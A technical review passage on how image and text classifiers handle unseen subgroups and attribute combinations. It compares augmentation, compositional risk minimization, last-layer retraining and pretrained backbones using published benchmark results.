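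On the controlled datasets, pretraining a ResNet-18 added 19 points. Simple augmentation added 7 points without pretraining and 2 with it. The two methods meant to protect the worst-performing groups, including group DRO, did no better than the standard network. This supports SubpopBench's conclusion that such methods do little for unseen groups. The larger gains came from pretraining and augmentation, which SubpopBench mostly held constant while comparing ways of weighting examples.

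Some of the benefit of augmentation is unrelated to shift. Jeon and colleagues found that every augmentation method also raised accuracy when the training and test sets had the same composition. This is not surprising with training sets as small as 65 images, where extra variety helps a network avoid memorizing individual pictures. But small datasets alone can't explain augmentation's success, because Wiles and colleagues had found that it did poorly when they reduced the amount of training data.

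The case for augmentation is weaker on the three real-world datasets. Jeon and colleagues call it the best approach there too, but without pretraining it scored lower than either standard ResNet. With pretraining, it scored almost 7 points higher than a ResNet-18 but only half a point higher than a ResNet-50. They report using a ResNet-18 for all algorithms, but the memory use they list for the augmentation methods on iWildCam is identical to the ResNet-50's, which suggests the half-point gain is the fairer estimate.

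These averages include a much better result on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a new hospital. A pretrained ResNet-50 scored 86.8%, simple augmentation averaged 89.4%, and a method called L2D reached 94.9%. L2D learns to change the style of the training images while it trains the classifier. It did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on iWildCam and fMoW, where a new location changes much more than image style.

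### Models without task training

Jeon and colleagues also tested vision-language models zero-shot, giving each model an image and a list of possible labels without training it on the task. Each model's accuracy is the same for every shift, because the shifts differ only in their training sets. The seven models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets. Most of the other methods, when pretrained, did better than these models on unseen values, low-data drift and the two combined, but worse whenever the training data had a spurious correlation. In those cases, the other networks had learned a misleading rule from the task's training data, which the zero-shot models were not trained on.

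On specialized images, the lack of task training was a serious disadvantage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, zero-shot | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 72.7 | 95.3 |
| Pretrained network with AutoAugment | 70.2 | 50.1 | 90.6 |

A score of 50% on Camelyon17 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the image-reading part of LLaVA-1.5 on the task data made it much more accurate than the conventional network, even though the test images still came from new places. The low zero-shot scores were therefore mostly due to unfamiliar subject matter rather than a failure to handle new hospitals or cameras. Rewording the question changed LLaVA's zero-shot score on dSprites by 37 points. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their absolute scores are weak evidence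 of how current models perform.

### When augmentation can supply the missing group

Suppose a network trains on red and green hearts and will be tested on blue ones. An augmentation that shifts colours at random turns some of the training hearts blue and keeps their label, so the network sees blue hearts in training even though nobody collected any. Reweighting cannot do this because it only changes how much existing examples count. The person who chose the augmentation supplied the knowledge that hearts can be any colour.

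In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose "targeted" augmentations, which vary misleading features and preserve useful ones. Some features that differ between domains, such as the number of trees in front of a camera, have no lasting relation to the class. Others, such as the habitat, are still useful, since an African elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Flipping an image changes neither kind of feature, while replacing the whole background at random changes both and so discards the habitat.

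In the linear model they analysed, misleading features correlate with useful ones by chance when there are fewer training domains than independent domain features, and adding images from the same domains does not remove the correlation. With nine microphones, for example, background hum might be loudest where a certain bird is common. Randomizing the hum removes this correlation and leaves fewer features to sort out, so the model can generalize from fewer domains.

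On Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues varied the strengths of the two dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue. This raised the best accuracy on a new hospital from 75.3% to 90.5%, with only three hospitals in the training data. Wiles and colleagues had found that ordinary colour changes hurt performance on the same dataset. The results probably differ because varying the dyes produces colours that another laboratory might produce, while arbitrary colour changes also distort the contrast that makes a tumour visible.

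Gains were smaller where the new domain was more complicated. For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. The best score at new locations rose from 33.3% to 36.5%. On birdsong recorded by new microphones, a similar method raised the best score from 31.8% to 37.8%.

Pasting can also create an unseen combination, such as a landbird over water, but the rule about species would prevent it. If no camera over water had photographed a woodpecker, the method would never paste one there. The rule preserves the useful information in habitats but leaves the gap in the data unfilled. Someone who knows that woodpeckers fly over lakes could drop the rule for that background.

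Changing an image's colour, crop or background cannot produce a new subclass, because turning a bloodhound into a papillon means changing the ears, coat and build together. In the BREEDS experiments, where noise and erasing had barely helped, Santurkar and colleagues found that training on images repainted in artistic styles gave consistently worse results. They suggest that texture may be an important feature for these classes. Fur helps identify a dog of any breed, so an augmentation that makes texture unreliable removes a core feature. Stain colour in a tissue sample, however, can vary without changing the diagnosis, which is why the same general technique can add 15 points at a new hospital and almost nothing for a new breed.

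## Experiments that remove one attribute combination from training

An experimenter can test how a classifier handles landbirds over water, such as a woodpecker above a lake, without having trained on any, by deleting that group from a dataset that contains every group. Mahajan and colleagues did this for each group in turn. They deleted the group from the training and validation data, trained on the rest and tested on all the groups. Because the test images stay the same, a comparison with a model trained on every group shows how much the missing group reduces performance.

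The experiments used five datasets that contain all their groups: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The networks were a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Two of the methods compared, logit correction (LC) and supervised logit adjustment (sLA), correct a network's class scores for how often each class occurs with each attribute in training. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) is the paper's own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with all groups in training and then with one group deleted, averaged over the deletions.

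| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | LC | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 → 43.0 | 87.3 → 42.3 | 88.7 → 75.5 | 89.7 → 77.3 | 86.0 → 78.7 |
| CelebA | 52.0 → 39.0 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 86.7 → 57.4 | 89.0 → 81.8 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 → 60.5 | 80.7 → 63.8 | 80.0 → 68.2 | 80.0 → 63.0 | 74.7 → 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 → 7.5 | 57.0 → 34.3 | 74.3 → 54.3 | 71.7 → 55.0 | 74.7 → 58.7 |
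| CivilComments | 61.0 → 55.9 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 67.3 → 65.7 | 66.3 → 65.6 | 70.0 → 67.9 |

Every method loses accuracy on every dataset, by anywhere from less than a point to 60 points. The losses are smallest on CivilComments, probably because it has eight demographic attributes. Removing toxic comments about one group still leaves toxic comments about the other seven in the training data.

Deleting the landbirds over water from the Waterbirds training set lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 62.3% to 28.0%, and group DRO's from 87.3% to 11.7%. Group DRO probably then gives the most extra weight to the 56 waterbirds on land, making the network more likely to predict "waterbird".

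Some deletions also improved accuracy, which the averages don't show. Removing non-blond men from training raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 52.0% to 86.7%. In the full training set, 98% of men are not blond, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The deletion removes nearly all the men, which eliminates the shortcut. Deleting blond women instead lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 4.0%. It also cut the share of blond people in the training set from 15% to 1%, so class imbalance accounts for part of the drop.

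Deleting a large group also leaves the network with far less training data. In Waterbirds, for example, landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images. Deleting a small group better isolates the effect of its absence, but even then the published scores are for the worst-performing group in each test, which may not be the deleted one.

### Separate scores for the bird and the background

CRM assumes that class and attribute each make their own contribution to how probable an image is:

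p(x | y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a)

The "energy" E₁ is low when image x fits class y, and E₂ is low when it fits attribute a. Z is a constant for each group that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula requires only that the evidence an image gives for water over land be the same for both kinds of bird, apart from a constant. It would fail if, say, spread wings were a sign of water in waterbirds but of land in landbirds. The pixels need not be a sum of a bird and a background.

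Suppose a photograph of a woodpecker above a lake has energies of 1 for landbird, 4 for waterbird, 5 for land and 2 for water. Each group's energy is the sum of its bird energy and its background energy.

| | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Waterbird | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

If the training data contain no landbirds over water, that group's energy can still be calculated from the other three. Adding the energies for landbird on land and waterbird over water, then subtracting the energy for waterbird on land, gives 6 + 6 − 9 = 3. This is the lowest energy in the table, so the missing group fits the photograph best. If the groups are equally common and have the same Z, a classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 49% when it considers only the three groups in the training data, and 95% when it also considers the fourth.

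To apply this, Mahajan and colleagues first train a network to predict the whole group, bird and background together. Its last layer has one output per class and one per attribute value, which makes four outputs for Waterbirds and 66 for the 360 groups of NICO++. The score of a group is

−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) + log p(y, a) − B(y, a)

where p(y, a) is the group's share of the training data and B is a learned constant that takes the place of log Z. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, runs over the groups that occur in training.

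This leaves B undefined for a missing group. Its Z is a total over every possible image, which nobody can compute directly, so the second step estimates it from the training images:

B*(y, a) = log of the average over training images of exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / D(x)

D(x) = Σ p(y′, a′) exp(−E₁(x, y′) − E₂(x, a′) − B(y′, a′)), summed over the groups in training

If the network has learned the group probabilities correctly, D(x) is proportional to how common image x is in the training data. Dividing by D(x) corrects for averaging over training images rather than over all images equally. This is importance weighting applied to single images, so the theory requires every image to have some chance of occurring in every group. In practice, few training images look like landbirds over water, so the estimate could be noisy.

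At test time, CRM uses B* for all groups and replaces the training shares with equal ones. It then adds the probabilities of "landbird on land" and "landbird over water" to get the probability of "landbird".

### Which missing combinations the theorem covers

The subtraction in the bird table also works for larger tables if the right cells are filled. To identify those cells, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for its class and a one for its attribute value. A missing group lies in the "discrete affine hull" of the training groups if its list is a weighted sum of theirs, where the weights may be negative but must add up to one. In the bird table, the weights are +1, +1 and −1.

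Their theorem states that CRM then gives the exact group probabilities for the test data, provided that

- the additive energy formula holds for all combinations,
- the images within each group follow the same distribution in training and test,
- the first step has learned the training probabilities perfectly, for every possible image, and
- the shares of the groups at test are known.

The first condition is an assumption from outside the data. Without it, the training data do not determine how to label the missing group, as the general argument about two labelling rules shows. No real network meets the third condition, and CRM's equal shares are only a guess at what the fourth requires.

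With two attributes, the hull can be read from a grid with a row for each class and a column for each attribute value, where the filled cells are the groups in training. Two filled cells are connected if a series of moves along rows or columns leads from one to the other, with each move ending on a filled cell. The hull includes every cell where a row and a column of the same connected set cross. In the bird grid, three filled cells are connected, so the hull includes the fourth. If training has only landbirds on land and waterbirds over water, the two filled cells share neither a row nor a column, and CRM cannot determine the other two. Mahajan and colleagues proved that this limit is strict for additive energies, because some models fit every training group exactly and are still wrong outside the hull.

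A connected set can be small. One full row and one full column are enough. For the 60 classes and six settings of NICO++, that is 65 groups, while the training data contain 337. With more attributes, the required fraction is much smaller. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, but about 1,660 drawn at random determine all the others with a probability of at least 90%. In simulations with two attributes, where the additive formula held by construction, CRM predicted an attribute with about 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the combinations.

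An attribute value that never appears in training is outside the hull. If no training image shows snow, every training group has a zero in the position for snow, and no weighted sum of zeros is one. CRM has no energy term for snow, and for the same reason it can't handle a new hospital or camera location. The proof of strictness concerns new combinations of familiar values, so it doesn't rule out another method that could handle snow.

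### Large gains on CelebA, small ones elsewhere

When one group was removed from training, CRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 14 points higher than that of group DRO, the next best method. Most of that lead came from removing blond men, which left CRM at 88.0% and group DRO at 51.7%. When blond women were removed, the two methods scored about the same, at 73.3% and 71.7%.

On the other datasets, CRM's lead over the best alternative is 5.2 points for MetaShift, 3.7 for MultiNLI, 2.2 for CivilComments and 1.4 for Waterbirds, where the lead is about the size of its standard error. For landbirds over water, sLA scored 78.7% and CRM 73.0%, though both scores varied a lot between runs. The NICO++ results are inconclusive. Mahajan and colleagues removed its missing groups from the validation data as well as the training data, and CRM then scored 40.3%, with a standard error of 4.3 points,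 compared with 35.3% for ERM and 37.3% for VREx.

CRM's advantage grew when they added eyeglasses, hats and earrings to the CelebA labels, making 32 groups, and again deleted one group at a time. CRM averaged 63.2% accuracy on the worst group, and LC, the next best method, averaged 34.3%.

Much of CRM's worst-group accuracy depends on the estimated constants B*. With the constants learned in training instead, it fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA. It also depends on using equal group shares. When CRM used the true shares in the CelebA test set, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 34.1% because blond men are rare in that set.

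These results contradict the claim that no training method helps with unseen groups, at least for unseen combinations. The sLA result on Waterbirds is enough to show this, since sLA was 34 points better than ERM with a group missing. The SubpopBench study based its conclusion mainly on methods that don't use attribute labels. CRM and sLA need these labels for the training images, so they can't be used by someone who hasn't thought of the relevant attribute, such as water.

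### Birds with one altered feature

An experimenter can also leave the training set intact and create test images with attribute combinations missing from it. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of visible features, such as "blue crown", and then predict the species from that list alone, so that a person can check their reasoning. Here the model has to predict the feature, and the species serves as the background. If every blue jay in training has a blue crown, a model can predict the crown's colour from the species instead of from the crown itself.

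The test therefore needs a blue jay with, for example, a yellow crown. When asked for one, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues had the generator draw two pictures at once, one of the blue jay and one of a bird on which a yellow crown looks natural. This type of generator starts from random noise, which it predicts and removes step by step. In the early steps, they averaged the two noise predictions wherever these were similar. They then generated the rest of each picture independently and kept only the blue jay.

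The researchers generated 500 images for each pairing of a species with a new feature and kept the 50 to which another model gave the highest confidence scores for that feature. People then checked samples and rejected some pairings, which left 38,400 images covering 768 pairings. Volunteers correctly identified the new feature in 94.0% of the images they saw.

The table gives the accuracy of four concept models, in percent. They trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

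| Model | Reports the new feature | Doesn't report the old one | Same features, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two parts trained separately | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
| Standard, two parts trained together | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 |
| One network per feature | 0.4 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |

The standard models identify nearly every feature correctly in ordinary photographs, but they predict the removed feature in almost half of the altered ones. They have evidently learned to recognize the species and predict its usual features. Their training labels encourage this, because every photograph of a species has the same list of features. Training on labels for each individual photograph did not help, and the first model's score on new features fell to 32.8%, although these individual labels are unreliable.

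The first column covers only features that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no", as the third model nearly does, would score zero. The gap between people and models is therefore better evidence than the fact, stressed by Bader and colleagues, that every score in the column is below the 50% expected by chance. Some of that gap could be due to the artificial look of the pictures, although a species classifier trained on CUB recognized all the unaltered generated birds of the 33 species in the test.

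Broader training data did not remove the problem for CLIP-type models, which learn from large collections of captioned images. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the best of these models picked the new feature 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people.

### Putting examples back

The deletion experiments also measure the effect of adding a missing group back to the training data. Small groups are the most informative. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent without and with the group, from Mahajan and colleagues' results.

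| Group | Training images | ERM | Group DRO | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 38.3 → 62.3 | 67.0 → 87.3 | 79.3 → 89.7 | 83.7 → 86.0 |
| Landbirds over water | 184 | 28.0 → 62.3 | 11.7 → 87.3 | 78.7 → 89.7 | 73.0 → 86.0 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 27.7 → 52.0 | 51.7 → 91.0 | 54.7 → 86.7 | 88.0 → 89.0 |

Just 56 photographs of waterbirds on land are worth 24 points to ERM and 20 to group DRO, and the 184 landbirds over water are worth 76 points to group DRO. For blond men, CRM had little left to gain. (The group also returns to the validation data, which affects the choice of settings.)

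These results cover only the two extremes. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) provides the closest evidence for the range between them. The researchers refitted the last layer of an ERM network on held-out data, varying how much of the data came from the worst group while keeping the total constant. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 portraits from each group. When the worst group, blond men, was cut to a quarter of that number, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the full improvement over ERM.

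Recovery would probably be slower for a group that was truly missing, because the backbone here had already trained on 1,387 blond men and the 23 portraits were needed only to adjust the last layer. The refitting also balanced the classes, which ERM had not done, and LaBonte and colleagues consider this a major reason for the early gains on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the smallest amounts of data were fewer than ten images and gave erratic results.

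More images of the common groups do not make up for a lack of images from the others. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) compared refitting the last layer on all the available data with refitting it after discarding the surplus from larger groups, and found no significant difference.

To find the rare images, LaBonte and colleagues selected the held-out images on which the finished network disagreed most with a copy saved early in training, and asked for labels only for those. The selection contained a larger share of the worst group than the held-out data as a whole. On CelebA, refitting on the selected images gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced refitting on all the held-out images, and used fewer than 3% of the held-out class labels. The method can work only if the unlabelled pool contains some blond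 men.

A handful of examples may also misrepresent their group. If all ten training photographs of landbirds over water show harbours at dusk, a network may learn to recognize dusk. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed how standard datasets divide their rare groups between training and test, so that the rare examples in training differed from those at test. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under these conditions. Their method extends group DRO to allow for images that differ from those in training by a distance of up to ε/√n, where n is the number of examples in the group. The distance allowed is therefore five times as large for a group with four examples as for a group with 100. A group with no examples gives the method nothing to measure the distance from.

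Pan and colleagues' idealized model shows how much of the recovery depends on proportions alone. Suppose shape and background are equally easy to recognize, at the moderate level they used for their grid of training mixtures. The training set has 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds, with the waterbirds split equally between land and water. The table takes the linear classifier that does best on the training data and gives its accuracy on landbirds over water. These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured.

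| Landbirds over water, per 1,000 training images | Accuracy on that group (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 50 | 86 |
| 100 | 88 |
| 250 | 92 |

The model recovers about half of the lost accuracy once the group makes up 5% of the data, a fifth of its share in a balanced dataset. The model assumes unlimited images, so it doesn't account for the risk that a few examples are unrepresentative. Its initial failure is also much milder than ERM's 28% on Waterbirds.

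Developers choosing which images to collect next usually move straight towards equal groups. Pan and colleagues instead calculate how adjusted accuracy, the mean accuracy over the groups, changes with three proportions: the share of waterbirds, the share of waterbirds that are over water and the share of landbirds that are on land. They then add data in the direction that raises adjusted accuracy fastest. For many starting mixtures this direction differs from the one towards balance, and in their experiments on images and text, following it improved accuracy more efficiently for some of these mixtures. The calculation needs only an estimate of how easily a network can recognize shape and background. That estimate can be made from three groups, so a developer could plan the collection before having any images of the fourth.

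## Pretrained backbones on unseen subgroups

A developer whose fine-tuning data contain no photographs of landbirds over water can still choose a backbone that was pretrained on some, since pretraining collections may include thousands of photographs of birds above lakes. Most of the image networks in the deletion experiments started from pretrained weights and still failed on missing groups, so the remaining options to try are a different backbone or more pretraining data.

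### Eleven backbones on NICO++

Yang and colleagues compared eleven pretrained image backbones on Waterbirds, CheXpert and NICO++. Only NICO++ has groups missing from its training data. Five of the backbones are ResNet-50 networks and six are vision transformers (ViT-B), which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Supervised pretraining uses labelled images. Barlow Twins, DINO and SimCLR use unlabelled images, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million images, ImageNet-21K has 14 million, and SWAG has 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels. The two CLIP models learned from 400 million and 2.3 billion captioned images.

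The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after standard training (ERM).

| Backbone | Pretraining | NICO++, attributes unknown | NICO++, attributes known | Waterbirds, attributes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins, ImageNet-1K | 33.3 | 40.0 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO, ImageNet-1K | 39.5 | 39.5 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, ImageNet-1K | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 40.0 | 25.0 | 67.0 |
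| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 40.0 | 40.0 | 74.5 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 2.3 billion pairs | 30.0 | 33.3 | 45.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, 400 million pairs | 33.3 | 33.3 | 26.5 |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1K | 40.0 | 30.0 | 63.9 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 33.3 | 20.0 | 49.4 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 50.0 | 48.0 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, SWAG | 50.0 | 50.0 | 82.7 |

With supervised pretraining and unknown attributes, the ViT-B scored 33.3% on NICO++ when pretrained on ImageNet-1K and 50.0% when pretrained on either larger collection. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining data improve worst-group accuracy. They also ran JTT and DFR on each backbone. For all three methods, with and without attribute labels, the ViT-B scored 17 to 34 points higher after SWAG than after ImageNet-1K. These figures are evidence against the claim that backbones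 make little difference. Changing the training method sometimes helped too. With known attributes, for example, JTT raised the ImageNet-1K ViT-B's score from 20.0% to 33.3%.

The NICO++ scores are less informative about the missing groups themselves, because only 23 of the 360 pairs of object and setting are missing from training, and the worst pair in a test may be one that the network did train on. A better backbone could therefore raise the score without improving on the missing pairs. The scores are also noisy. ERM doesn't use attributes, so the two NICO++ columns differ only in how Yang and colleagues chose among trained models. That choice lowered the score of the supervised ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 from 40.0% to 25.0%.

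The gain is also not specific to unseen groups. On Waterbirds, where every group has training examples, the same three supervised ViT-Bs scored 49.4%, 69.9% and 82.7%, a larger rise than on NICO++. There was no consistent benefit on CheXpert. With unknown attributes, the ViT-B improved from 40.4% with ImageNet-1K pretraining to 52.5% with SWAG, but the ResNet-50 dropped from 59.2% with ImageNet-1K to 45.3% with ImageNet-21K.

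Dataset size can't be the whole explanation either. The larger CLIP collection has nearly 2,000 times as many images as ImageNet-1K, and the ViT-B pretrained on it scored 30.0% on NICO++. SWAG is about 250 times the size of ImageNet-21K and scored the same.

### Extrapolation and bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct a bias in those data. For example, pretraining may help a model fine-tuned only on daytime photographs when it is given night scenes. But it won't stop a model from using the setting to tell cats from dogs if 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors.

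Their argument begins with logistic regression, a linear classifier that computes a score w·x from the features x and predicts the class from its sign. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce

Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where the sum runs over the training examples and the label y is −1 or +1. Every adjustment is a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in some subspace W, training can change the weights only within W, and the final weights are

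ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

The training data alone determine w*. Pretraining affects the result only through the initial weights, so it can change the predictions for inputs outside W but not for those inside it. The proof requires the loss to have a minimum, so the classes must overlap slightly. If a boundary separated them perfectly, the weights would grow without limit.

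For example, suppose a classifier has one feature for shape (−1 for a landbird, +1 for a waterbird) and one for snow (0 or 1), and that no training photograph contains snow. Training brings the shape weight to 1.5 from any starting point but leaves the snow weight at its initial value. If that value is 2, a woodpecker in snow scores −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and the classifier labels it a waterbird. If pretraining sets the snow weight to 0.1 instead, the score is −1.4 and the label is correct. Both classifiers give the same label to every photograph without snow.

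Snow is an unseen value. An unseen combination can behave quite differently in the same model. Write each group as its shape, its background and a constant 1, with water as +1 and land as −1. The missing landbirds over water are then a combination of the three groups in training:

(−1, +1, 1) = (−1, −1, 1) − (+1, −1, 1) + (+1, +1, 1)

The missing group therefore lies inside W, and the choice of initial weights has no effect on it. If the classifier also has a feature for the interaction between shape and background, the missing group lies outside W and the choice does affect it. Real networks have thousands of features, so we can't tell from the theorem how they will classify a woodpecker above a lake.

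Cohen-Wang and colleagues count the missing groups of BREEDS and SubpopBench among the shifts that require extrapolation. This is reasonable for a new hospital or a new breed. But with a missing combination, the inputs are new and the training data are also biased, so their account gives no clear prediction.

### Testing the account on ImageNet

A pretrained network is usually more accurate on all images, including familiar ones, so a higher score on unfamiliar images doesn't prove that it extrapolates better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use effective robustness, the accuracy a model gains beyond what its score on familiar images would predict. For example, if networks trained from scratch score 75% on ordinary photographs and 25% on sketches, a pretrained network that scores 75% on the photographs and 40% on the sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points.

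One study used 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet to establish the usual relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a shifted dataset. It then measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, meaning how far their accuracy exceeded what that relation predicts. The largest had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the originals, the best gained only 1.80 points.

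They then altered ImageNet in four ways to control the type of shift. Two of the shifts are "in-support", meaning that every test image could plausibly have come from the fine-tuning data. In one, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints. In the other, 500 of the classes were rare in training and common at test. In the two "out-of-support" shifts, the test images were either randomly tinted or upside down, and the training images were neither. Pretrained ViT-B/32 networks had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and a substantial amount on the out-of-support ones.

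The one exception was that pretraining gave some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks generalize better from the few images without their class's tint. The same mechanism might contribute to the gains on Waterbirds, where 5% of the birds of each kind are on the unusual background. It would not help if the training data contained no such images.

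Natural shifts are harder to classify as in-support or out-of-support. For each of three test sets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish its images from ImageNet's, and called an image out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the test set. On ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support images. The benefit was still larger for those images after they adjusted for the images' difficulty.

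Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of up to four percentage points from sampling alone. On ImageNet-V2, 8,080 of the 10,000 images counted as out-of-support, but pretraining gave very little effective robustness on either the in-support or the out-of-support images. The researchers suggest that the out-of-support images may be harder without requiring extrapolation. On this account, pretraining helps only on out-of-support inputs, and it doesn't help on all of them.

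Satellite images provide further support. Networks were trained on images from 2002 to 2012 and tested on images from 2016 and 2017. Pretraining and DFR, which rebalances the last layer, each improved accuracy in the worst-performing region. They corrected errors on largely different images, and using both gave the greatest effective robustness. A developer with a biased dataset and unfamiliar test inputs may well need both.

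### Hair colour learned only from women

In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues withheld men entirely by fine-tuning only on images of women. The task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. The fine-tuning set contained 64 images, made up of 32 portraits and a copy of each in which an image editor had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse.

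A CLIP network fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and was more robust on the worst group than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA's more than 160,000 training images. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits also became more robust, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. At a given accuracy on women, the pretrained network was more accurate on men than the networks trained from scratch, and this comparison is the most relevant to extrapolation. Fine-tuning on unedited portraits of women, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond hair, also worked, but less well.

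Leaving men out of the fine-tuning data removed the gender shortcut, much as deleting only the non-blond men had done in the earlier experiments, and pretraining compensated for the missing images of men. The fine-tuning images showed only women, so they provided no training signal for ignoring gender. The model presumably learned to ignore it from CLIP's pretraining images, which must include many men with hair of every colour.

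### New animals with a pretrained backbone

Living-17 provides a similar test for unseen subclasses. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels and trained it on the seen subclasses in three ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer. Linear probing trains only the last layer. The third method does linear probing first, then full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

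| Method | Living-17, familiar subclasses | Living-17, new subclasses | Entity-30, familiar subclasses | Entity-30, new subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 63.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 97.8 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 62.3 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scores 58.2% on the new Living-17 animals, so the pretrained backbone adds 20 to 24 points. That is several times what any method in the BREEDS experiments gained without using images of the new animals. The backbone helps less on Entity-30, where networks trained from scratch in those experiments scored between 42% and 53%.

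Full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on the new animals but better on the familiar ones. To see how this can happen, suppose the right score for "dog" is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a trait of the training breeds and x₂ is a trait found only in new breeds. The pretrained backbone computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the last layer multiplies this by a number v. In the training images x₂ is always zero, so a model fits them whenever its final coefficient of x₁ is 1.

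Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed and learns v = 2, which gives the correct rule, x₁ + x₂. Full fine-tuning changes both v and the backbone's coefficient of x₁. If v starts at 0.5, both rise at the same rate until each equals 1 and their product is 1. The backbone's coefficient of x₂ stays at 0.5 because the training images produce no gradient for it, so the final score is x₁ + 0.5x₂. The training error is zero, but the new trait counts for only half of what it should.

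If fine-tuning starts from v = 2 instead, the error is already zero, so nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues proved versions of these results for linear networks with many features. They also found that features in a real network moved about 17 times less when linear probing came first. In that network, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animals by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new animals by 0.0167, a much smaller contrast than in the example.

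Over ten datasets, the average accuracy on unfamiliar images was 59.3% with full fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing and 68.9% with both. The largest difference was for a CLIP backbone trained on sketches of objects and tested on photographs, paintings and clipart, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Comparing backbones after full fine-tuning may therefore underrate some of them. Yang and colleagues' ERM results come from full fine-tuning, which may be one reason their CLIP networks did so poorly.

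### What pretraining has already seen

It is unclear whether the high scores on Living-17 count as performance on unseen subgroups. The backbone had trained without labels on all of ImageNet, including some 44,000 photographs of the supposedly new animals. These animals, such as papillons and gorillas, were missing only from the labelled fine-tuning data. The result is therefore close to that of Shen and colleagues, who raised accuracy to between 75% and 82% by adding unlabelled images of the new subclasses.

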